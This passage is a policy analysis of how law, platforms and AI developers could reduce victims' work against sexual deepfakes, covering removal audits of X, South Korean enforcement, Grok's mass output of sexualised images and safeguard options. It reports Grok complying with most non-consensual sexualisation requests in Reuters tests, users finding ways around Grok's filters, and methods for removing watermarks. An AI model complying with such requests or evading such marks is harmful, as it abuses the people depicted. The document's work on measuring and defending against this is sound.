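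A label can prevent some harms, such as voters believing an invented speech. It does much less for the victim of a sexual deepfake, whose classmates may know the picture is fake and pass it round anyway. The DEFIANCE Act is consistent with this, since a label would not protect the person who made the image from liability. A hidden mark might help the police or a platform trace an image to the tool that produced it, but the victim would still have to find and report the copies. Of all the duties that law now places on developers, labelling probably does the least to reduce victims' work.

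### Developers who cannot pay

Liability works poorly against developers who can't be identified or can't pay. Many nudify apps have anonymous owners who can close one site and open another. A volunteer who publishes an open-weight model may have no money to pay damages, which economists call being judgment-proof. Large penalties may deter honest small developers from publishing while barely affecting the anonymous ones.

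Minnesota's law partly avoids this problem by exempting any service that requires a user's "technical skill" to nudify a picture. The exemption probably covers a developer who publishes a general model that takes expertise to misuse, but it doesn't cover someone who turns the model into a one-click app. Liability falls on the person who makes the abuse easy. But the exemption also protects the model's developer when skilled people adapt it for everyone else, which is close to what the plaintiffs accuse Stability AI of allowing.

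A levy could raise money even when nobody can identify or sue the developer responsible. In 1980 the US Congress created the Superfund to clean up toxic waste. The law made the responsible companies pay where possible and taxed the oil and chemical industries to help clean up sites where nobody could pay. Britain has charged gambling companies a compulsory levy since April 2025 to fund research, prevention and treatment. No country has a comparable levy on AI developers to fund the removal of sexual deepfakes. The closest legal measure is Minnesota's plan to pass penalties to victims' organisations.

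The levy on AI developers would be small. South Korea's national centre had a budget of 4,359 million won in 2025, or about 3 million US dollars. If AI developers' combined sales in the country were 1 trillion won, a levy of 0.44% would cover the whole budget (4.359 billion ÷ 1,000 billion). Victims of synthetic or edited images were about 15% of the people the centre helped, so a levy of 0.07% would cover their share. Companies below a certain size could be exempt, which would address the objection that small developers cannot pay.

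The objection to a flat levy is that it charges careful and careless companies the same rate. Careful companies then pay to clean up after their competitors and after free models that bring in no revenue to tax, which is hard to reconcile with the polluter-pays principle. A government could lower the rate for developers that pass an independent test of their safeguards, much as insurers charge careful drivers less. It would have to update the test as the tools changed, and it would still need a ban to deal with the makers of nudify apps.

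## How platforms respond to reports

A right to removal helps victims only if platforms comply with it. If platforms removed every sexual deepfake within hours of a request and kept it down, there would be much less reason to make them search for deepfakes without being asked, and state agencies would have fewer requests to follow up. The most careful test of how a platform responds to reports dates from 2024, before American law required any platform to remove intimate images.

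### The 2024 audit of X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of reporting a nude image to X. The study was an audit, in which researchers pose as ordinary users to see how a system treats them. Its lead author, Li Qiwei, later led the interviews with 13 American victims.

Posting real victims' pictures would have harmed them, so the researchers used AI-generated nudes of five fictional women. They ran each picture through facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that it didn't resemble a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures, making 50 posts. The researchers waited at least ten days in case X found the posts itself. Then, posing as the women in the pictures, they reported 25 posts on X's form for non-consensual nudity and the other 25 on its copyright form.

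| | Copyright form | Non-consensual nudity form |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal law | X's own policy |
| Home address required | Yes | No |
| Official identity document required | No | Yes |
| Link to the original picture required | Yes | No |
| Posts removed within 21 days | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | None removed |
| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

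X removed the images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, the fastest after about 13. It never answered the nudity reports, although its policy banned such images and called for permanently suspending the original poster.

### Why the copyright form worked

Platforms probably act more readily on copyright reports than on reports of non-consensual nudity because of the money at stake. Damages for wilful copyright infringement can reach $150,000 per work, while ignoring a report of non-consensual nudity carried no comparable federal risk in 2024. Li told Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, that legal pressure works and platform goodwill doesn't.

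The two forms also differed in other ways. A copyright notice included a link to the original picture, so a moderator could compare it with the post. A nudity report asked X, which allows consensual nudity, to judge whether the woman had consented. It also required an identity document, which the women in the study did not have because they were fictional. These differences could explain refusals or questions, but not three weeks without a reply. When the researchers sent a shorter copyright notice in a trial run, X replied asking for more information.

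The copyright claims were also false, because American law gives no copyright in a picture that AI makes without a human author. X still accepted all 25 claims and suspended the accounts that had posted the pictures. The result supports critics of the Take It Down Act as well, since they expect platforms facing a deadline to delete reported material with little checking. Li told Hindi that mandatory fast removal risks taking down other material along with the abuse.

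Platforms may also respond less to the Act than to copyright law, because victims, unlike copyright owners, can't sue over a missed deadline.

The audit was too small to show that X ignored every nudity report. If X had been removing 11% of nudity reports at random, all 25 in the audit would still have failed about one time in twenty (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). The reports may not have been independent either. X removed all the copyright-reported copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so it may have made five decisions about the nudity reports instead of 25. With only five decisions, even a removal rate of 45% would produce no removals about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Chance is still unlikely to explain the gap between the forms, because if they worked equally well, five successes with the copyright form and five failures with the nudity form would happen less than 1% of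 the time.

The test covered one company in one year. The researchers made all five fictional women young and white so that race would not affect the comparison. The posts averaged eight views, and X might act faster on an image that is spreading.

### Copyright notices to smaller sites

Copyright notices worked much less well outside X. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tracked 1,564 copyright notices about intimate images, covering 70,502 links, from Lumen, a public archive of removal requests based at Harvard. A program repeatedly checked whether each link still worked. Only 4% of the links stopped working within 48 hours, and more than half still worked after 60 days.

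Most of the notices came from performers protecting work they sell, so the figures are less informative about victims of private abuse. The program checked whether a page loaded, so it probably missed some cases where a site had deleted the picture but kept the page. The paper's figure for Google is hard to use because the abstract gives 11.7 as the median number of days Google took to delist a link, but the introduction gives 11.7% as the share of links delisted within 48 hours.

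The researchers also examined more than 54,000 notices from 2012 to 2024. In the non-commercial cases, the most frequently reported sites were small, and many were outside the reach of American courts. X has staff, advertisers and assets in the United States, so a lawsuit is a real threat to it. The owner of a small foreign site can ignore both a notice and the Take It Down Act at little risk.

### Since the American deadline took effect

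Nobody appears to have repeated the X audit since the Act's removal rules came into force in May 2026. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, from November 2026, still cites the 2024 result as evidence of how X handles these reports.

For Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, reporters checked 16 services three times between 12 and 19 May for a way to report a sexual deepfake. By the legal deadline, they had found one on every service except Apple's App Store. On five services they found no form for people without an account, although two of those companies said they would offer one from 19 May. Victims may still have trouble finding the right page. Indicator cites a review by Rachel Keels, a Cornell Tech student, who found that ads for paid removal services can push the platforms' own forms down the search results.

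A working report form doesn't mean that the platform acts on reports. X had a form in 2024, and the researchers used it 25 times. Meta told Indicator that it had already been complying with the Act for several months, but nobody has published a test of that claim.

As of late September 2026, the FTC had announced no case against a platform for missing the deadline and had not published the number of complaints it had received. Its known actions are the letters to 15 large companies and 12 nudify services. Telegram was not among the 15, although the FTC lists messaging services among the companies the Act covers.

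The lack of an FTC case could mean that platforms are complying, that victims don't know they can complain, or that the FTC is investigating, since it usually keeps investigations confidential until it acts. Without complaint totals, outsiders can't tell which explanation is closest to the truth.

In *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, Cole (2026) reported in September that a man sentenced under the Act had received 15 years for crimes that included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. The Act's maximum is two or three years per offence, so much of the sentence must reflect other crimes or several counts. The case shows that prosecutors will use the Act against individuals, but it is not evidence of how quickly platforms respond.

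*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* also cites a 2026 study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, which found that a new American regulation did not reduce activity on three forums where people make sexual deepfakes. A duty to remove images could still work on ordinary platforms, but victims would keep facing new images if such forums stayed active.

### South Korea's requests to foreign companies

South Korean authorities have published more figures than American authorities have, though most of them don't measure removal. At the Amnesty International forum in August 2026, police said they had sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received answers to about 15,466, or 58% (Jung, 2026, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*). These requests ask companies for identifying information, such as the phone number behind an account, and do not ask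 them to delete anything.

The 58% response rate is probably an upper limit on how often the police learned something useful, because a company can answer that it has no information. The other 11,231 requests got no answer. Cho Seung-no, the Seoul police investigator, wants South Korea to station liaison officers in the countries where the main platforms are based and to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty that helps police in member countries obtain electronic evidence from each other. The Council of Europe invited South Korea to join in 2023, but South Korea has not yet done so.

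The standards commission's removal figures count correction requests, which are its formal demands that a company delete or block something. By October 2026 it had issued 19,197 of these for sexual deepfakes that year, according to 김 and 안. It had issued 16,179 in the first half of the year, so if the two totals count the same things, the monthly average fell from about 2,700 to about 750 after June. The abuse may have declined, but the first half probably also included some of the 69,000 items that piled up while the commission had no functioning panel.

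The leader of the commission's proliferation prevention team told the forum that when officials ask overseas sites to remove content, "compliance is rare", and that the commission has no practical way to compel them. Platforms fulfilled about 71.5% of the national centre's requests in 2025. That figure includes requests to cooperative companies such as Google and Naver, whereas the commission sees more of the hard cases because the centre turns to it when a site has already ignored a request.

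When a foreign site refuses to remove an image, the commission has internet providers block the site. On an encrypted connection, a provider can normally see which site a customer is visiting but not which page, so blocking a single picture means blocking the whole site. That is reasonable for a site that exists to publish abuse but hardly possible for X or Google, so the commission depends on large foreign platforms to cooperate.

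A block also leaves the original picture online abroad, and people in South Korea can still reach it through a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country. Jung notes that the material can also keep circulating through foreign servers and content delivery networks, which store copies of a site's files around the world so that pages load faster. A block may keep a victim's classmates from coming across the picture, but she still has to watch for new copies.

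### Telegram's promise

Before the 2024 scandal, Telegram had a reputation for ignoring the South Korean authorities. That September, the standards commission said that Telegram had apologised, deleted 25 items at its request and supplied an email address for future requests. Later that month Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, announced that the company would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. French authorities had arrested Durov a few weeks earlier in an investigation into crime on the platform, so the new policy may have been a response to pressure from France as much as from South Korea.

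Telegram seems to have kept its promise about user data, at least at first. In January 2025 Seoul police arrested the leader of a Telegram blackmail ring with 234 victims and said that Telegram had given them data for an investigation for the first time. Early that year, police said Telegram was answering more than 95% of their requests. In 2021, by contrast, police had warned Ruma, the former Seoul National University student, that Telegram rarely identified anyone.

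The 58% covers all foreign services together, so nobody outside the police can tell whether Telegram has kept this up. If it has, the other companies must have answered fewer than 58% of their requests overall.

There is less evidence about removal. Telegram deleted what the commission first asked it to, but the commission's 2026 totals do not separate Telegram from other services. Someone also has to find an item before it can be deleted, and a victim outside the chat room can't do that, though the police may now be able to learn who runs the room.

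### What is left after a removal

Even a prompt removal can leave other copies up. In trial runs before the audit, Li and colleagues posted the same picture twice on X and filed a copyright report about one copy. X removed only the reported copy, even when the same account had posted both. No published test shows whether platforms now meet the Take It Down Act's duty to look for identical copies. Removal also doesn't prevent re-uploads like those P8 faced.

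Closing a whole site has similar limits. In June 2026 American authorities seized the domains of websites that had published sexual deepfakes of women without their consent (TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). The 47 leftover records that Shultz found through Google more than a month later came from one of the seized sites.

These traces remain because seizing a domain gives the government control of the web address but does not by itself delete anything else. Visitors see an official notice, but the files may still be on the owner's server. A search engine keeps its own record of the old page, which can include a title and a short extract, until it revisits the page or someone requests an update. A leftover record does much less harm than the picture, but it can still connect a politician's name with a deepfake site.

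Google lets people ask it to update a search result when the page behind it has changed or been removed. The person named in the result has to know it exists and make the request. An agency that seizes a site could do this more easily by asking search engines to drop every page under the domain at once.

On 7 October 2026, American prosecutors announced another seizure, of two domains that sold stolen nude pictures of young women and girls. These were leaked photos rather than deepfakes. According to the Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026), French police simultaneously arrested a 25-year-old man suspected of being the main administrator. A seizure alone does not prevent a site from reopening at a new address, but an arrest makes that harder. Neither can recover the copies that customers have already bought and could upload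 elsewhere. One collection on sale supposedly held 6,200 files.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could repeat the 2024 audit under the new law, on several services of different sizes and at least one search engine. Each report would need its own picture and account, so that a platform could not deal with many reports in one decision. If the true removal rate were about 90%, measuring it to within five percentage points would take about 138 reports per service (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05²), or nearly 1,400 across ten services.

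The researchers should record how many images each platform removes within 48 hours, and whether it also removes identical and cropped copies. They should post each image again a week later to see whether the platform blocks it. They should also falsely report some lawful pictures, with the subjects' permission, to measure how often platforms wrongly remove them.

An audit on this scale puts realistic nude images online, and moderators have to look at them. Li and colleagues chose X over Reddit partly because Reddit relies on volunteer moderators, who would have had to review the images unpaid. A test that included small forums would run into the same problem.

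Real removal requests could provide better data than audits, without anyone having to make new images. South Korea's national centre supported deletions in about 318,000 cases in 2025, and its staff check afterwards whether each picture has gone. If the centre published each company's median removal time and the share of images removed within 48 hours, its figures would cover far more cases than any audit. They would probably make platforms look more responsive than they are to ordinary victims, because the centre has direct contacts at several platforms and an ordinary victim has none. Comparing the centre's figures with an audit's would show how much a platform's response depends on who makes the request.

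Platforms hold the most complete records of how they respond to reports. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* calls on them to add their Take It Down figures to the transparency reports that many already publish on copyright and child abuse material. The figures would depend heavily on how platforms define compliance. For example, a platform that receives 1,000 requests, rejects 400 as incomplete and removes 594 of the remaining 600 on time could report 99% compliance, although only 59% of all requests led to removal on time. A useful report would therefore include the number of rejected requests, the reasons for rejection and the number of posts restored after a complaint.

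Platforms may not volunteer figures that make them look bad, but the FTC can order companies to report them without first accusing them of anything. It could then publish totals without publishing the requests. Li and colleagues could study copyright notices only through an archive that makes them public, but publishing requests to remove sexual deepfakes can expose victims. In 2026, South Korean victims learned that an outside website had published removal requests with the personal details still in them.

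## Which tasks AI developers could take over

A platform can respond to a sexual deepfake only after someone posts it. A company that runs its own image generator is involved earlier, because it receives the source photo and the request, makes the image and has some information about the account used to request it. How many of the victim's eight tasks a developer could take over depends on whether it has access to any of this.

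Developers have six options: refuse requests for sexual deepfakes, keep records that identify the user, hash their own output and share the hashes with platforms, mark the output as AI-made, answer questions from victims and police, or pay other people to search. Paying others can help with any task, whoever made the image, so the table covers only what developers could do themselves.

| Task | Company running its own model | Nudify app built on someone else's model | Open-weight model on a private computer |
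|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing the image, which removes all eight tasks | Can refuse most requests | Won't refuse, though its suppliers can cut it off | Can limit what the model learns before release |
| 1. Learning that the image exists | Could sometimes warn the person | Has no reason to | Nothing |
| 2. Searching for copies | Can list its own output, but not copies elsewhere | Only if police seize its files | Nothing |
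| 3. Saving evidence | Can keep the request, photo, output and time | Only if police seize its files | Nothing |
| 4. Identifying the maker | Often can, from login, payment or IP address | Sign-in and payment companies may know | Nothing, unless a mark survives |
| 5. Reporting to each service | Can send hashes to platforms | Nothing in practice | Nothing |
| 6. Chasing replies | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
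| 7. Watching for re-uploads | Can supply hashes for platforms to match | Nothing in practice | Nothing |
| 8. Dealing with police | Can answer requests for data, but not give the victim's statement | Rarely answers | Nothing |

The last column is almost empty because only the user sees what happens on a private computer. The operator of a nudify app could do nearly everything a large company can, but makes money from the abuse. The EU's ban on such apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still reachable in the EU a day later.

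### What Grok's users could do

The best evidence on refusing requests comes from Grok, because its developer, xAI, also owned the platform where the images appeared. xAI added an adult-content mode to Grok's own website in August 2025, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms. By December, X users could reply to a stranger's photo, tag Grok and ask it to change the person's clothes or pose. The altered picture then appeared in the same public thread.

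Requests surged after 31 December, when Elon Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) calculated for the New York Times that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They ran AI models over 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

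The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated the number at more than 3 million. It classed about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, including images of men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because of sampling error alone, the true total could be about a fifth higher or lower.

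Most of these pictures were probably not sexual deepfakes in the strict sense, since the Center also counted pictures of people in underwear and swimwear. Some users may have asked for pictures of themselves, but most probably did not, since AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts tagging Grok were replies to other people.

### What xAI changed

On 8 or 9 January 2026 (reports differ), X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

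AI Forensics found that 53% of a sample of 20,000 images on X from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%. Most of that fall came before X announced the block, so the limit on free users or some unannounced change must have caused much of it. Verified users made 22% of the images before the limit and nearly all of them afterwards. If verified users kept requesting images at the same rate, the number of images in minimal attire fell to about 4% of its earlier level or less (0.22 × 10 ÷ 53).

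A developer can therefore cut the supply within about two weeks of deciding to. *Grok'd*, a report by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British research organisation, gives one reason why this can be easy. CIR's analysts collected 1,625 requests posted on X in one hour on 7 January, and more than half used similar or repeated wording. They argued that X could block such phrases without hindering other users. The sample came from keyword searches, which tend to find repetitive wording, so the true share may be lower.

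The changes did not cover Grok's own website and app. CIR found that the website required no login. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations users had with Grok outside X, and the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that British law did not let Ofcom investigate the standalone service for producing illegal images. AI Forensics notes a similar gap in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

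The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes how Reuters tested the chatbot after the announcement. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. A drop of that size would happen by chance about one time in ten. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, so their developers had already solved the problem, at least for simple requests.

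In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had still found explicit material on Grok's platform. In July, Huo reported that a free version of Grok returned an error when asked to put a woman in a bikini, while Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused.

Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, and X's three annual risk reports to the EU never assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The EU's investigation was still unresolved in early December 2026. Britain was also still investigating in October (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

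### The study of Grok conversations

The most detailed measurement after the changes is *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, by three researchers at Delft University of Technology. X refused their request for data, so they used ten accounts to load the public page of Grok's replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok produced an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images from 50,041 of those conversations.

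An AI model, Qwen3.5, read each conversation and flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have requested and received intimate imagery of a real person. One researcher checked every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with images. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person shown, and excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%. The daily share was usually in the low single digits and peaked slightly above 6%.

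Three researchers independently labelled 200 conversations to test the method. Their agreement was substantial, at about 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model missed very few cases but flagged many harmless ones.

The category is broader than sexual deepfakes. Users asked for more revealing clothes in 60.4% of confirmed conversations, a sexualised outfit in 54.1%, and the removal of clothing or more exposed skin in 42.2%. Many asked for several changes. Even the last group includes requests to open a few buttons. Filters that check only for nudity or explicit words would miss much of this, because a change of costume seems harmless unless the photo is of a stranger.

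| Who the images showed | Share |
|---|---|
| Content creators | 25.1% |
| Celebrities | 23.9% |
| Private individuals | 22.7% |
| Adult content creators | 6.2% |
| Politicians | 5.3% |
| Others | 16.7% |

About 81% of the people shown appeared to be women, and 86% of the conversations targeted one person. The researchers could check gender reliably, but the AI model assigned the right public role in only 52% of a test sample, so the shares in the table are rough estimates.

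X could have prevented up to 687 of the 1,526 cases (45%) by permanently excluding each user after their first confirmed case. The cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of everyone who asked for an image. Of these, 170 repeat users accounted for 857 cases, all but 170 of which came after the user's first. Nine users accounted for 309 cases. By then, only paying subscribers could make these images on X, so excluded users would have struggled to return under a new name.

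The study has three important gaps. It covers only public posts, so it misses the website and app, where the abuse was more explicit. It begins a month after X's changes, and the earlier estimates counted revealing images whether or not anyone had asked for them, so the 3% cannot be compared directly with those estimates. The sample includes only conversations in which Grok made an image and leaves out requests that Grok refused, so the 3% measures how much of the output was abusive, not how often the safeguards failed.

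### Where the images come from

How much work developers could save victims depends on how many images come from services that can refuse to make them. At its peak in 2023, MrDeepFakes hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, according to Conger and colleagues. Grok produced far more images than that in a day or two. But the MrDeepFakes videos were explicit and most of Grok's images were milder, so the comparison exaggerates Grok's share of the worst abuse.

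American reports of child abuse material do not offer much better figures. Companies must report such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the charity that runs Take It Down. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Of these, 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI division and contained nothing that police could use. Another 133,000 did not explain how anyone had used AI. Only about 182,000, or 12%, described users making, possessing or altering images, or trying to.

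The form causes part of the confusion. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society explains that companies tick the same generative AI box whether they have found old abuse images in training data or a user has just made a new one. The reports also come only from companies that can see what their users do, so images made on private computers rarely appear in them.

For open-weight models, researchers can count downloads. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable versions of image models adapted to depict particular individuals, 96% of whom were women. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, though each download might lead to thousands of images or none.

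Developers of open-weight models can act before release, as Stability AI did in 2022 when it filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion. Huo describes research which found that a more recent version produced a larger share of explicit content than version 2, and that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it. Filtering therefore worked, but many users chose another model, and nobody could withdraw copies of the earlier version that people already had. Stability AI says it has robust safeguards.

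Offenders also choose between hosted services. The lawyer for a woman identified as Jane Doe 4 told Huo that police said the woman's stepfather used Grok because it was more responsive than other models. Yet about 80% of the abusive users in the Delft study appeared only once. People who try something because it takes only one reply are probably less likely to install and adapt a model at home, so refusals by large services should stop many of them even if committed offenders switch to another model.

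### Keeping records that identify the user

Hosted services often fail to keep or share the records that would identify a user, even when the law requires a report. In 2025 xAI sent NCMEC more than 135,000 reports, but over 90% were unusable at first because they contained too little information about the user. None of Amazon's 1.1 million reports was usable. According to NCMEC, Amazon's representative said the company had designed its systems not to keep information about the user or the content.

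Companies improved their reports under pressure. Fernández (2026), who runs xAI's government affairs in the Americas, told the Senate committee that xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by 10 January. He wrote that every report from 2026 contained fuller data, including IP addresses, which xAI would keep for 12 months. NCMEC later confirmed that all the companies under scrutiny were sending more usable reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

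Fernández's account is incomplete if the allegations in Jane Doe 4's lawsuit are true. She alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images from one childhood photo, and that xAI sent NCMEC a single tip in February. She also alleges that the tip included none of the abusive images, and that xAI did not supply his IP address despite repeated official requests.

xAI's own totals are also hard to reconcile. In April Fernández counted more than 127,000 reports so far in 2026. In a lawsuit against a user in July, xAI counted 73,604 reports for the year, along with 52,222 suspended accounts and at least 244 arrests, according to Techdirt. The larger number may include the resubmitted reports. Using the smaller one, there was about one arrest for every 300 reports, though arrests often follow months later.

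The American reporting duty covers only sexual images of children, so a developer that notices a user making sexual deepfakes of an adult colleague does not have to tell her or the police. It could tell her only if it knew who she was. X often would know, because users made many of the pictures by replying to the person's own post. A notice to that account would spare the victim the first task, finding the images. Some people would be distressed to learn of an image that nobody else had seen, so the notice should not display it.

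Keeping records of everyone's requests reduces users' privacy. A developer could limit this by keeping full records only for requests that its filters flag or that someone later reports. It should also give users' names only to people with the legal authority to ask for them.

### Hashing the output

Victims of deepfakes often cannot use StopNCII because they don't have the file. The AI developer has it, at least when the image is created, and could store a hash of every image its model makes. PDQ hashes are 32 bytes each, so hashes of all 4.4 million images that Grok posted in those nine days would take up about 141 megabytes, which would easily fit on a phone.

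If a victim sent the developer one sexual deepfake, the developer could compare its hash with the stored hashes to find the account that requested it. It could then check what else the account had made from her photo and send platforms the hashes of every abusive version. In a case like Jane Doe 4's, police or a victim would have to find only one of the 7,000 images. Without the developer's hashes, platforms could not use hash matching to catch the others until someone found them.

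Hashing is most useful for sexual deepfakes that get past the developer's filter. There is little point in a filter that recognises such an image, hashes it and then delivers it to the user. Nor should the developer simply send platforms the hashes of all its output, since most of it is lawful. Some deepfakes get past the filters of even careful companies, because users look for gaps. CIR's analysts found two ways around Grok's safeguards in 15 minutes, and The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user* reports that xAI accuses the defendant of engineering requests to defeat them.

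A cropped copy can still escape a hash match. The developer would also have to keep its hashes for years, since victims may not discover an image until long after someone made it. A 12-month limit would be too short for many of them.

### Whether AI marks survive copying

A victim who finds a deepfake usually doesn't know which tool made it, so she can't ask the right developer for help. She or the police could identify the tool from a mark in the picture. On 2 December the EU began requiring developers of generative systems that were on the market before August to mark their output in a form that computers can read, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026).

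The simplest mark is a note in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture itself. OpenAI warned in 2024 that most social networks strip metadata from uploads and that taking a screenshot also removes it. Many sexual deepfakes spread through social networks and screenshots.

An invisible watermark lasts longer because the developer hides it in the picture itself, as tiny changes to the pixels. Researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria tested one in *The Stable Signature* (2023). After they cropped pictures to a tenth of their content, software still recognised the mark more than 90% of the time, and it wrongly flagged fewer than one in a million unmarked pictures. Such a watermark should survive ordinary sharing among classmates.

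Watermarking is weaker against someone who wants to remove the mark. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024) that an image model can redraw a marked picture almost unchanged but without the mark. Their method removed four kinds of pixel watermark, but they thought marks built into the content of the picture would be harder to erase. Users of an open-weight model can often switch off the marking or retrain the model until it stops adding marks.

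Marks would therefore help most when careless people share images made with large services. To identify the user as well as the tool, the mark would need a code for the individual image, and the developer would need records linking that code to an account.

### AI help for victims

Developers of language models could also help victims write reports. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation*, a pilot study published in August 2026, tests a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The victim chooses a language, and the chatbot asks short questions, one at a time, about where and when the abuse happened, when the victim discovered it, and whether they can still reach the images. It then drafts a report for the platform and the police. It does not ask for the victim's name, which is sensible given that the requests sent to Google were exposed. The victim copies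 the draft, adds personal details and sends it.

Three legal and police experts tested the tool, but no victims did. On a four-point scale, the experts agreed or strongly agreed that it collected enough information, gave accurate instructions and produced usable text. Their written comments are less favourable than the scores. One expert "agreed" that the instructions were good but is also reported as rating them poor. Another "agreed" that the draft could go straight to a platform but is reported as disagreeing about how far platforms would engage.

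The sample draft published with the study has practical faults. It gives a victim in Germany 112 as the police number, but 112 reaches the fire and ambulance service there, and the police number is 110. It describes images shared on WhatsApp but includes no link or other detail that would help the company find them, and it lacks the good-faith statement that the Take It Down Act requires. A newer model and better instructions could fix these faults.

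Even a perfect draft would save little time. The victim with 40 copies in the earlier example would spend 80 hours in a year finding, documenting and reporting them. If the chatbot saved two hours on writing the first account of the abuse, which the victim could reuse, the total would fall by 2.5%. The tool is more valuable to people who would otherwise give up because they couldn't start writing, but they would still have all the other tasks to do.

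Software reduces the victim's work only when it acts without the victim. South Korea's national centre already uses software to search for child sexual abuse material without the victim's involvement. A similar tool for adults could send removal requests, record when the 48-hour deadline passes and complain to the regulator. The victim would still have to authorise it and trust whoever runs it with the images, and platforms would need a way to check that the requests are genuine.

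### What would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the share of images that come from each kind of tool. A centre that handles thousands of cases could measure each share to within five percentage points by tracing a random sample of about 400 sexual deepfakes, using marks, police files and suspects' devices. Images nobody could trace would need their own category, since many of them probably came from open-weight models. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) instead studied which models people on the forum 4chan use, which covers only people who discuss their methods.

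Researchers also need to know how many users switch to another service when one starts refusing. Helplines could compare the number and type of new cases in the weeks before and after X's changes in January 2026, and traffic to nudify sites over the same weeks would show whether blocked users had moved there. In the earlier example, the time saved for victims would no longer cover the cost of the safeguard if more than five in six blocked users moved.

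Independent testers could repeat the Reuters requests every month on each large service's app and website, with a few hundred requests instead of 55. Regulators could ask developers how many police requests they answered, how quickly, and how many outputs they had hashed after a victim's report. NCMEC could replace its single box for generative AI with separate boxes for training data, attempted images and finished images. A fair trial of a drafting tool would give it to some victims and not others, then compare the hours each group spent and the number of images removed.
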